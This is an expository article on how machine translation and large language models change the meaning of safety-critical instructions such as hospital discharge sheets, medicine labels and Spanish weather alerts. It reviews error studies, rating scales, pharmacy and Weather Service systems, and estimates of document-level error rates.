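# Semantic drift when AI systems rewrite, summarize or translate safety-critical instructions

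## How a rewrite can change an instruction

Semantic drift is a change of meaning between a source text and its rewritten version, whether it happens in one step or several. Rewriting here includes machine translation, simplification, summarizing and editing. AI systems now do all four with texts that people's safety depends on, including hospital discharge instructions, directions for taking medicines, warnings and consent forms. The result usually reads well, but a reader who follows it may do something the original writer never asked for.

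About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well". Hospitals commonly wait several days for a professional translation, while a machine can produce one in seconds, which makes machine translation attractive. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared the two at Seattle Children's Hospital, where translators scored both versions without knowing which was which. In one of the errors they describe, parents were told to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding, but the machine translation called it a "test tube". In another, the "changes in sensation" a patient could expect after surgery became "changes in poetry".

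A critical detail is a piece of the source, such as a dose, a prohibition or a condition for seeking help, whose loss or change could lead a reader to harm. A change to such a detail is a critical error. Faults of grammar and style are not critical errors as long as the reader can still work out the detail.

### How the systems produce text

Neural machine translation uses a model that its developers train only to translate, on large numbers of sentence pairs. The model cuts the source sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. Then it writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and given the words it has already written, and picks a likely one. For a source x and a translation of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability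 of the whole is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

After the first token, each factor depends on the words already written, which favour a continuation that reads naturally, and on the source x, which ties the sentence to its original. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes these systems as language models of the target language, conditioned on a representation of the source.

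A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, also writes token by token. Its developers train it on general text and then train it further to follow requests. The prompt contains the source text and the request, so x now covers both, along with anything else in the conversation. The model also has more freedom, because a request like "Put this in plain language" has many acceptable answers. It can fill in what the source leaves open with whatever its training makes probable.

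Neither procedure includes a check of the finished text against the source. Developers can add one, and recent LLMs often work through a draft before they answer, but any corrections come from the same token-by-token process as the draft.

A fluent sentence can therefore be wrong in several ways. In the extreme case, the source has almost no effect on the output. Researchers call the result a hallucination, which Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, describe as a translation "detached" from the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers provoked hallucinations by inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the output that the model had to continue. They then measured how much each source word contributed to what followed, and found that the source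 words contributed little.

Fluent errors are more likely when the subject matter is unfamiliar to the system. In the 2019 study, human judges rated translations of texts from fields that the systems had not seen in training. On average, 35% of the neural translations were fluent but inadequate, against 4% for the older statistical method, which assembled sentences from stored phrases. The 35% figure is not a reliable estimate for current products, but the comparison is still useful because bad statistical translations were usually easy to recognize.

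Ambiguous words cause more ordinary failures. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, ran medical sentences through Google Translate into Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages with little digital text to train on. The system translated "stool" as a small chair and "mass" as a collection. The team explains that general training data may contain many sentences in which "mass" means a collection and few in which it means a lump. Other errors looked more like gaps in vocabulary. In Tigrinya, the system consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide", so a second attempt would probably not have exposed the mistake.

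The same team had an LLM, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, paraphrase the English before translation. This fixed some sentences and damaged others. "Stump" became "remaining part of your hand", although the source had not named a limb.

Informatics leaders at Seattle Children's strongly preferred a neural machine translation model because they worried about LLM hallucinations. The worry is fair, but neural machine translation models also hallucinate, and researchers were studying the problem before ChatGPT existed.

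### The kinds of change

Eight kinds of change matter most for instructions, and medical studies provide examples of most of them. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) compares Google's Spanish and Chinese translations of six sentences from a diabetes pamphlet with those of certified translators. *Critical error categories and examples*, a set of guidelines by the computer scientist Lucia Specia for translators marking dangerous errors, gives examples of critical changes alongside harmless ones.

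| Kind of change | Source text | Rewrite | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I do not feel good", then an order to take rescue medicines | "I do not feel good", and nothing more | Martos and colleagues |
| Addition | Ask about taking "medicine to protect your heart" | Ask about taking "Chinese medicine" | Chen and colleagues |
| Wrong term | Nasogastric tube | Test tube | Martos and colleagues |
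| Altered number or unit | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms | Nigatu and colleagues |
| Lost or added negation | "Strict non-weight bearing" | "Strict weight bearing" | Nigatu and colleagues |
| Changed strength | You must not drive | You should not drive | Invented |
| Lost condition | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "You will catch the coronavirus" | Specia |
| Changed scope (who, when, how long) | "You required" a transfusion | "You will require" a transfusion | Nigatu and colleagues |

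The kinds of change in the table overlap. A missing "non-", for example, is both an omission and a lost negation. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) separates how the meaning changed (the system mistranslated, invented or deleted something) from the type of content affected, such as a number, a name or an instruction. The table combines the two. The type of content is more useful to someone checking a text, because they can list the doses and prohibitions in the source before any rewriting starts.

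Small omissions can cause serious harm. One Amharic translation told the patient to take 500 mg by mouth twice daily for seven days and kept nearly everything else in the sentence, but omitted the name of the drug, amoxicillin. Nigatu and colleagues found that omissions made up a larger share of life-threatening errors than of merely high-risk ones, because the missing text was often a negation, a drug name or a whole phrase of necessary information.

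Some mistranslated terms are easier to notice than others. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) includes two examples. In Armenian, ibuprofen became an "anti-tank missile", which no patient would act on. The other example was an instruction to stop taking Coumadin (a blood thinner) until a doctor had reviewed the results, meant for a patient whose level of the drug was too high. In the Chinese translation, Coumadin became soybean. Avoiding soybean is believable dietary advice, so a patient could follow the instruction and keep taking the drug.

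Connecting words can be mistranslated too. The English sentence "Do not blow your nose or put pressure on your facial fracture" contains two prohibitions. Google's Farsi translation replaced "or" with "because" (and "blow" with "explode"), which turned the second prohibition into a reason for the first.

### Four rating scales

Most medical studies of machine translation score each sentence or passage on four scales from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work on patient education texts, and print it in full. In condensed form:

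| Score | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not understandable | 0% of the information | Totally different | Dangerous to the patient |
| 2 | Marginal, several grammatical errors | 25% | Misleading addition or omission | Impairs care |
| 3 | Understandable despite several errors | 50% | Partly the same | Delays necessary care |
| 4 | Few grammatical errors | 75% | Almost the same | Unclear effect on care |
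| 5 | Reads like a newspaper | 100% | The same | No effect on care |

A higher score is better on every scale, including severity, where a 5 means a harmless error or none. Martos and colleagues call an error clinically impactful if it scores 1 to 3. Adequacy measures only how much of the original the translation keeps, so a translation that keeps everything and adds something false can score 5. The separate meaning scale is intended to catch such additions.

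*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scales to ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. In Taira's study, bilingual volunteers from outside health care scored the first three scales and a clinician scored severity. In the Seattle study, professional translators scored all four, and pediatricians settled the cases where a translator could not judge the clinical effect. Because different kinds of raters scored severity, a 4 in one study may not be equivalent to a 4 in the other.

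A rater can judge fluency without the source, but not the other three, which concern the relation between two texts. According to a list of translation error types on the website of W3C, the web standards body, one can likewise assess accuracy "only by considering this relationship".

Fluency and safety scores can differ widely, as two of the pamphlet sentences show. A certified translator rendered "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you" in Spanish as an instruction to take the medicine prescribed by the doctor. The Spanish was good but left out how to take the medicine, and the raters gave it 4.67 for fluency and 3 on each of the other scales. Google's Chinese version of a sentence about eating tasty food with less salt and fat was clumsy but safe, scoring 2 for fluency and 4.67 for severity. The evidence is thin, with six sentences and three raters per language, but in Seattle's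 larger sample the machine's Spanish was also clearly less fluent than the professionals' and about as safe.

A system that handles a language badly tends to score low on all four scales, as the Seattle machine did in Somali. But a particular sentence can be fluent and still be wrong. Al Sharou and Specia's annotators were all translators, yet some misjudged errors because the translation sounded fluent and they had not checked it against the source. Averaging the four scales can also hide harmful errors. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the three tools on the pooled score, yet raters found potentially harmful errors from two of the tools and none from ChatGPT-4.

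### When a change is harmless

Many changes do no harm. In Seattle, a translation that told families to call "the Orthopedic Resident" and dropped "on-call" scored 5 for severity, where a higher score means less harm, since the telephone number and hours were intact. Specia accepts 32 Fahrenheit for 0 Celsius because the number was converted along with the unit. An addition may even help. *Machine or Human?* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2017) tested the question "What should they be?", which a patient might ask about blood sugar and blood pressure readings. A human translator replaced "they" with "my numbers" in Spanish. Raters scored that version lower than the app's literal translation for adequacy and meaning, but higher for severity.

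Whether a change in wording matters depends on what the reader has to do with the sentence, so closeness to the original wording is a poor test. Specia treats the change from "strongly recommend" to "recommend" as harmless in a remark about throwing a product away. The same change could matter a good deal in advice against driving after an anaesthetic. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) has LLMs sort translations into critical and non-critical. It counts a negation or polarity as critically wrong if the translation has "materially" strengthened or weakened it, so someone still has to decide what is material and for whom.

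One Seattle translation changed "lethargy" to "excessive sleeping" in a list of reasons to call the doctor. The error was scored 4, meaning its effect was unclear. That score seems about right for a child getting over a cold. But after a head injury, a parent might think a child who is hard to wake is just tired, and not call.

Translation companies deliberately weight errors by severity when they score a text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. A critical error either makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. A buyer of legal translation might tolerate 5 points per thousand words, and a buyer of user-to-user technical help 28, so a thousand-word help text with one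 critical error and no others would pass on points alone. Many systems therefore fail a text automatically for a single critical error, which seems the only defensible rule for safety instructions.

The rule depends on people recognizing critical errors. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators per language mark 100 machine-translated sentences in Chinese, Italian and Arabic. The translators agreed substantially on whether a sentence contained a critical error, with an average kappa of 0.71 to 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.42 to 0.62. The sentences were comments by Wikipedia users, and half were picked because they looked hard to translate, which may have raised agreement on whether a critical error was present. One error counted as critical changed "two and a half times" to "double" in a complaint about the length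 of somebody's signature. That change would probably harm no one, but in a dosing instruction it would cut the dose by a fifth.

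## Preparing the source: what must survive and which words are fixed

Someone who understands the instruction should list its critical details before a system rewrites it. The job is harder afterwards, because a fluent rewrite gives no hint of what has gone missing. Here is a short medicine sheet, invented as an example:

> Take one 5 mg tablet by mouth once a day for 7 days. Do not take ibuprofen. Do not drive for 24 hours. If you pass black stools, go to the emergency department.

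The table breaks the sheet into its critical details. The changes in the last column are invented too.

| Critical detail | Source text | A change that could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | one tablet | two tablets |
| Strength | 5 mg | 50 mg |
| Route | by mouth | under the tongue |
| Frequency | once a day | with every meal |
| Duration | for 7 days | until you feel better |
| Prohibition | Do not take ibuprofen | Take ibuprofen |
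| Prohibition | Do not drive for 24 hours | Take care when driving |
| Condition | If you pass black stools | If your stomach hurts |
| Action | go to the emergency department | tell your doctor at the next visit |

Nearly every word of the sheet ends up in the table, so a rewrite can safely drop very little. Some details also depend on each other. A program that later compares the numbers in the two texts would find 5, 7 and 24 even in a version that banned ibuprofen for 24 hours and left out driving.

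Making the list also exposes gaps. This sheet is missing the name of the medicine and the time at which the 24 hours begin. A reader can't tell whether they may take ibuprofen again after day 7. The writer should fill these gaps before giving the sheet to an LLM, which may otherwise fill them itself.

Making the list takes a clinician a few minutes for a sheet this short, but would take much longer for a long discharge packet. The practice is supported by reasoning, not by a trial. The list also cannot correct errors in the source. If the clinician typed 50 mg instead of 5 mg, both the list and a perfect translation will contain 50 mg.

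### Faults in the source

Clinicians often write directions in shorthand. "QD" means once a day and "QID" means four times a day, so one extra letter quadruples the daily dose. A pharmacist might find the result odd and call the prescriber, but a translation system will usually produce a fluent sentence about four doses a day.

Ambiguous words are a problem even without typing errors. "Pass" and "stools" both have other meanings, and when Nigatu and colleagues used Google Translate, it turned "stools" into a small chair. "If your poop is black" is less formal but probably safer. Plainer words may also help the reader. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* cites a study in which patients understood translated labels better when the wording was simple, with "pill" instead of "tablet".

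It is less clear how much untidy writing harms a current LLM's output. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak et al., 2026) lists typing and dictation errors, missing information and complicated terminology among the faults that might spoil a translation. But when the team had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real free-text instructions into Spanish, only one translation received a substandard score from any reviewer. That reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", a normal term in some varieties of Spanish, and the team accepted the term on a second look. The study did not compare tidy instructions with untidy ones, so it cannot show that the faults are harmless.

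The word "once" is a notorious problem in source text because it means eleven in Spanish. If software leaves it in English on a Spanish label, the patient can read an instruction to take the medicine eleven times a day. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, found this error on labels from pharmacies in the Bronx, New York. Half of the labels contained at least one error. The study covered 76 labels, 43% of which mixed English and Spanish, according to Pharmacy Times. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) describes a man who was supposed to take two blood pressure medicines once a day but took 11 pills.

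Other errors look like misspellings. Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010) mentions "by the little" in place of "by mouth". The Spanish words *poca* (little) and *boca* (mouth) differ by one letter. Nearly all the pharmacies said a pharmacist checked the printed labels, but most of those pharmacists were not fluent in Spanish.

The programs that produced these labels predate neural machine translation, so the 50% error rate doesn't tell us how accurate current systems are. Translated labels have also become much more common. *Assessing the Impact of Language Access Regulations* compares two small surveys of pharmacies, in which the share that printed translated labels every day rose from 15% in 2006 to 67% in 2015. These figures don't show how many of the labels are correct.

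Once a clinician has supplied the missing facts, a prepared version of the invented sheet might read:

> Take one 5 mg tablet of [name of medicine] by mouth, one time each day, for 7 days. Do not take ibuprofen during these 7 days. Do not drive before 10 a.m. on Tuesday. If your poop is black, go to the emergency department.

This version is longer than the original, but it removes the ambiguity of "once" and makes clear when the driving ban ends. A system can still mistranslate any part of it.

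### Directions built from separate fields

A more thorough remedy is to have a system fill in the dose, route and frequency of a medicine direction as separate fields instead of writing free text. Fixed rules then turn the fields into a sentence.

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe such a system, MEDIC, in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. It is used at Amazon Pharmacy and rewrites English directions in English. Technicians there retype the prescriber's wording as a direction that patients can follow, and a pharmacist checks it. An error that the pharmacist catches and sends back is called a near miss. One error the team warns about is typing "daily" instead of "weekly" in a direction for methotrexate, a mistake that can kill the patient.

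MEDIC first uses rules to standardize the prescriber's wording. A small language model, DistilBERT, then picks out five components: the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information, such as "for pain". The team trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had labeled, plus synthetic variations. Finally, rules assemble the components into a direction using a medicine catalog, so the language model never writes any sentences itself.

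The system also has five reasons to make no suggestion at all:

- The direction conflicts with the catalog.
- A component has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- The frequency is missing.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction freely. One was a model they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescribers' directions and pharmacist-approved versions. The other was an early version of Claude, with up to ten examples in its prompt. Reviewers counted the errors that could have become near misses in the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions. The trained model made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best version of Claude made 4.38 times as many. Claude's errors were also more often clinically severe. One of them added a bedtime dose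 of insulin, which could be lethal.

MEDIC outperformed the trained model because it refused to make a suggestion in about 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the trained model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. But the trained model also wrote directions for the cases MEDIC refused, with misplaced confidence. A system that stops when a field is missing may therefore be safer overall than one that writes better directions. However, each refusal leaves a technician to type the direction unaided, and the refused prescriptions are the harder ones.

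The general-purpose LLMs tended to add details that were not in the source. In a few synthetic examples from December 2023, outputs from Claude, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro all implied that a medicine was a tablet or capsule when it was not. Adding details from the medicine catalog to the prompt improved the answers. Today's LLMs are far stronger, so the error ratios are out of date, but supplying the missing facts still takes little effort.

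When Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Amazon keeps the underlying near-miss rates confidential. Readers can't work out how many directions per thousand were wrong before or after, or how many errors got past the pharmacists.

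MEDIC can also compare a technician's typed direction with the prescriber's, field by field. It flagged 95.1% of past near misses in an offline test. It performed differently in live use, but the team gives no figure.

The approach runs quickly but takes a lot of work to set up. It requires expert labels, rules written with pharmacists and a catalog that the pharmacy must update as new medicines arrive. The study covers only directions with one value per component, which made up over 98% of Amazon's data. It excludes directions such as "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime", which are more prone to error. In the invented sheet, MEDIC could handle the first sentence, but it has no fields for the driving ban or the black stools. A wrong value that looks normal, such as "daily" for "weekly", satisfies all five rules unless the catalog contradicts it.

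Safety rules can add errors. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) tested a phone app that reads photographed prescriptions and enters the details into fields. A rule that matched numbers to nearby drug names caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

### Restricting the vocabulary

Longer texts rarely fit into fields, but their writers can agree on a limited set of words. The best-known example is Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for aircraft maintenance manuals. Its specification, ASD-STE100, contains writing rules and a dictionary in which an approved word generally has one meaning and one part of speech. "Follow", for instance, means "come after", so a writer who means "comply with" has to use "obey". A sentence in a procedure can have at most 20 words and normally contains one instruction.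 Companies add the names of their own parts and tools to the approved words.

Writers need training to use the specification, and they write more slowly at first. The specification contains no figure for how many translation errors its rules prevent. A writer can still choose the wrong approved word, and a translation system can drop "not" from a short, clear sentence.

A glossary also fixes the translation, with an approved equivalent for each important term in each language. But a word that is familiar in one country may be unknown in another. The US National Weather Service had this problem when it built a Spanish glossary for its AI translations. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, report that its forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had always translated "thunderstorm" as *tronada*. Cuban and Mexican staff did not recognize the word, so the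 glossary now uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*.

Human translators are not consistent either. Linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences of San Juan's past translations and removed more than 9,000 instances of problems such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms. Otherwise, the system would have learned the inconsistencies along with the vocabulary.

A glossary does not control what other systems later do with a text. In 2024, the National Hurricane Center published a Facebook post about Hurricane Beryl with the correct Spanish term for "storm surge", *marejada ciclónica*. Facebook's automatic translation showed the term to English speakers as "cyclonic dizziness".

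### "Watch" and "warning" in Spanish

A glossary also spreads a poor choice of word to every text that follows it. In American weather alerts, a tornado watch means tornadoes are possible, and a warning means one is imminent and people should take shelter. The Weather Service has translated "watch" as *vigilancia* and "warning" as *aviso*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has used *advertencia* sometimes for "watch" and sometimes for "warning", while the Weather Service used it for "advisory", a third, milder kind of alert.

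When a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, most residents were tuned to Spanish-language stations. Spanish radio used the word *aviso*, which a later study of the disaster judged too weak to convey an imminent threat to life.

For *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022), Trujillo-Falcón, Gaviria Pabón and colleagues surveyed 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States. Participants read a description of each alert and chose its name.

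| Answer | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the watch | 66% | 38% |
| Took the watch for a warning | 28% | 49% |
| Recognized the warning | 79% | 60% |
| Took the warning for a watch | 16% | 29% |

The rest did not know. The last row is the most worrying because someone who mistakes a warning for a watch may wait when they should be in a shelter.

The questionnaire may explain part of the gap. Participants saw either *vigilancia* or *amenaza* as the word for "watch", and either *aviso* or *alerta* as the word for "warning", chosen at random. But both Spanish descriptions began with "Esta alerta" ("This alert"), which could have steered people who had *alerta* as an option toward "warning", whether the description was of a watch or a warning. If so, the results overstate the confusion about watches and understate the confusion about warnings. English speakers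 didn't get this hint because "alert" was not one of their options.

The Spanish speakers also rated how urgent each word sounded, from 1 to 5. *Aviso* ("warning") scored 3.33 and *vigilancia* ("watch") scored 3.27, the two lowest of six words. *Advertencia*, the word for a mere advisory, scored 3.51, so it sounded more urgent than the words for a warning and a watch. The researchers recommended *alerta* (3.63) for "warning" and keeping *vigilancia* for "watch". They passed over two words with higher scores, partly because the agencies already used them for other alerts. The speakers rated the words in isolation, and the researchers left it to future work to test how people would interpret and respond to an actual *alerta*.

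Official terms also don't always reach the public. In March 2025, the Weather Service's New Orleans office announced on social media that its "warnings" were available in Spanish, but the Spanish text used *advertencias* instead of the official term.

### How the Weather Service translates by AI

The Weather Service began its AI translation program in 2021 and later chose the company LILT to supply the system. In a pilot in San Juan, bilingual forecasters corrected the system's drafts of hurricane bulletins. The system stored each approved sentence and reused it whenever the same English sentence appeared. For everything else, it wrote a new draft for the forecasters to edit. Weather bulletins suit this method because they are so repetitive. One type of hurricane advisory had taken 45 minutes to an hour to translate, and by 2023 it took 5 to 7 minutes.

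LILT measures quality by how closely its system's word predictions match the translators' edits. The score rose from an estimated 65% to 99% in the pilot. It can overstate accuracy, because the forecasters were editing the system's suggestions and any error they overlooked would count as agreement. A wrong wind speed also lowers the score no more than a clumsy preposition does. For urgent warnings, the service can send the text straight through the system without a human editor, and LILT calculates no score for those translations.

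The service therefore added its own check, in which a second system translates the text back into English and software scores the result against the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues illustrate the scores with the heading "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish machine translation was identical to the human one, while the French one changed "outlook" to "forecast". Yet the Spanish scored 0.72 and the French 0.94 on COMET, a neural measure of similarity in meaning on which 1 is the best score. One short phrase can't test the whole method, but it shows that these scores are not error rates.

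The team reports no error rate from human raters for either the edited bulletins or the automatic warnings, which is a serious gap in a system that people may rely on during a tornado. Visitors to the service's translation website can rate each text thumbs up or down, but someone who reads only the translation is unlikely to notice a missing sentence. A disclaimer refers readers to the English version in case of doubt, but that is little help to people who can't read English.

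Technical limits can also change a message. The service's systems use a character set that lacks some accented letters, so its Spanish phone alerts may use simpler wording to avoid those letters.

The project cost about $2.7 million over fiscal years 2022 to 2025, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The contract with LILT expired in the spring of 2025, and the service suspended its automatic translations. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) includes an official notice that the translations should resume by April 28. The service requested no fiscal year 2026 funds for the project.

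The translations have continued, but they don't yet cover the whole country. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. They offered Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. A later conference poster, Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues' *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (2026), reports that 31 offices were issuing warnings in up to 12 languages. GAO also found that the National Weather Service had set no measurable performance goals for the project, and its parent agency agreed to draw up a new plan.

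From 2028, wireless carriers must support mobile phone alerts that use templates, a stricter form of fixed wording, in English and 14 other languages. A template leaves a machine much less to translate, but it can only cover situations its writers foresaw. Local alerts often contain details such as evacuation orders, and someone will still have to translate any that the template doesn't cover.

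## Translating medical instructions: how often the meaning changes

The most useful figures come from Seattle Children's Hospital, where Martos and colleagues studied translations of 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024. A translation company and Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's neural machine translation service, each translated all 34 into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The team divided the texts into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and other professional translators scored the human and machine versions of every section by the same standard.

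The table shows the share of sections with a clinically impactful error, meaning one that the rater expected to delay or impair care, or to harm the patient.

| Language | Machine | Professionals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 3.0 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 7.2 |

On this measure, the machine matched the professionals in Spanish, but almost none of its Somali sections were fit to use. The professionals' figures are higher than one might expect. One in five of their Chinese sections may really have been capable of affecting a child's care, or the Chinese raters may have been strict. It isn't possible to tell from the study which is true, because only one person rated each section after a shared practice round. But the same person always scored both versions of an instruction, so a strict rater would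 have marked down both. The ratio is therefore safer than the raw percentages for comparing languages, and by that ratio Chinese was no worse than Vietnamese. Raters may still have favored the professionals if they recognized the machine by its clumsy phrasing.

The instructions were real, but most were not written for one patient. Twenty-seven were entirely template text, and only six were entirely free text. A hospital can pay a professional to translate a template once and then reuse the translation, so it needs machine translation mostly for free text. The study contains little free text.

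Microsoft lets customers adapt the service with their own documents. The hospital supplied 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, but the option did not exist for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the adapted and standard versions on two instructions per language and found an improvement only in Vietnamese, so the study used the adapted version for Vietnamese and the standard version for the other languages. Two instructions per language are weak evidence for that choice, but a hospital can't assume that adapting a system with its own documents will improve the translations.

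The team also tested whether the machine translations were noninferior to the professional ones, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 0.2 points on the five-point scales for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie below it. Spanish passed for adequacy and severity but failed for fluency. For meaning, the Spanish interval ran from −0.04 to 0.20, which the team counted as a failure because it touched the limit. The other three languages failed on all four scales.

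### From a section to a whole document

A patient takes home the whole document, and one critical error in it may be enough to cause harm. If a section contains an error with probability p, it is free of errors with probability 1 − p. A document of n sections is then free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that an error in one section makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

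1 − (1 − p)^n

The Seattle instructions averaged 148 ÷ 34, or about 4.35, sections. For the machine's Spanish, this gives an expected document error rate of 1 − 0.93^4.35, or about 27%. The raters found a clinically impactful error in 8 of the 34 documents, or 23.5%. The next table compares the expected and observed rates for all four languages.

| Language | Machine, calculated | Machine, observed | Professionals, calculated | Professionals, observed |
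|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 27% | 24% | 27% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 48% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 96% | 88% | 62% | 59% |
| Somali | over 99% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

Every observed figure is lower than the calculated one. This would happen if errors clustered, so that the same number of faulty sections fell in fewer documents. Clustering is plausible because a system that mistranslates a term once will often mistranslate it each time it appears, and a text full of jargon is hard to translate throughout.

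But unequal lengths would produce the same gap. The instructions ran from 76 to 1,177 words, and a fairly long document is already almost certain to contain an error, so extra length adds little to the chance. Suppose that half the Chinese documents had two sections and half had seven, with independent errors in 52% of sections. Even without clustering, the short ones would contain an error 77% of the time and the long ones 99%, for an average of 88%, which is the rate the raters observed.

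The gap for the machine's Spanish translations is about one document, which could easily be chance. The best evidence for clustering comes from the professionals' Spanish translations, where ten faulty sections fell in only four documents, compared with the roughly nine the formula predicts. Unequal document lengths hardly change that prediction at such a low error rate.

The formula is still good enough for planning, though it overestimated the risk in this study. At 7% per section, a packet of ten sections has about a 52% chance of containing at least one clinically impactful error. For an average Seattle document to have less than a 5% chance, the rate per section would have to fall to about 1.2%. No system or professional translator came close to that rate in any language.

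Eight of the machine translations into Spanish contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional translations. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but a real doubling of the risk could easily go undetected in a sample of 34.

### Large language models in Spanish

Other teams have tested LLMs, mostly on instructions from emergency departments. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, whose underlying model dates from 2023, with Google Translate. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and in Chinese. Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

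Accuracy looks much better when measured by sentence than by section. If 90% of sentences are accurate, the formula gives a 34% chance that a four-sentence section contains at least one inaccurate sentence. This figure is not directly comparable with Seattle's 7%, because many inaccuracies are harmless.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a conference abstract from May 2026, evaluated translations of 53 randomly selected instructions. Clinicians had written the instructions in their own words, and the researchers left in the spelling and grammar mistakes. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o (a 2024 model) and professional medical interpreters each translated all 53 into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, for a total of 477 translations. Other interpreters scored the translations without knowing the source of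 each one, and often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

In this study, the noninferiority margin was 0.5 points. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools met that standard for adequacy, meaning and severity, but not for fluency. No method produced significantly more clinically significant errors than the others, but the abstract omits the error rates, which a hospital would most want to know.

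The best Spanish results come from Claude Sonnet 3.5, another 2024 model. Carreras Tartak's team collected 100 of its translations, which averaged 5.0 out of 5 for severity, where 5 is the best score. The team had refined its prompt on batches of 10 to 20 instructions from the same emergency department, so another hospital might not do as well at first. Even if none of the 100 translations contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3%.

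### What happened when patients received the translations

Nearly all of these studies examine only the translated text. A pilot study, *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations to patients. It enrolled 65 Spanish-speaking adults in an emergency department. The first 22 received the usual instructions from their doctor, and the other 43 received the same plus a translation Claude made on the spot. A Spanish-speaking physician reviewed every translation within 24 hours, so patients might well have gone home with a translation before it was reviewed.

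The physician found one clinically significant error, in a translation that used *conducción* for "driving". The word can also mean conduction, as of heat or electricity. The abstract does not quote the sentence, so it is unclear how a patient would have read it. But advice about driving is often a prohibition, and a prohibition that the reader can't recognize has the same effect as one left out. This kind of error is also hard to catch, because *conducción* is a correct dictionary translation and only the context shows that it is a poor choice.

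One error in 43 translations is a rate of 2.3%, but with so few translations the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 12%. The pilot is therefore compatible with Carreras Tartak's result and also with an error rate several times higher.

The researchers also interviewed patients within eight days of discharge, reaching 13 of the 22 in the first group and 30 of the 43 in the second. They scored each patient's understanding of seven topics on a scale of 1 to 4. On most topics both groups had median scores between 3.5 and 4, with no significant difference. The usual instructions may already have been enough for these topics, or the interview may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

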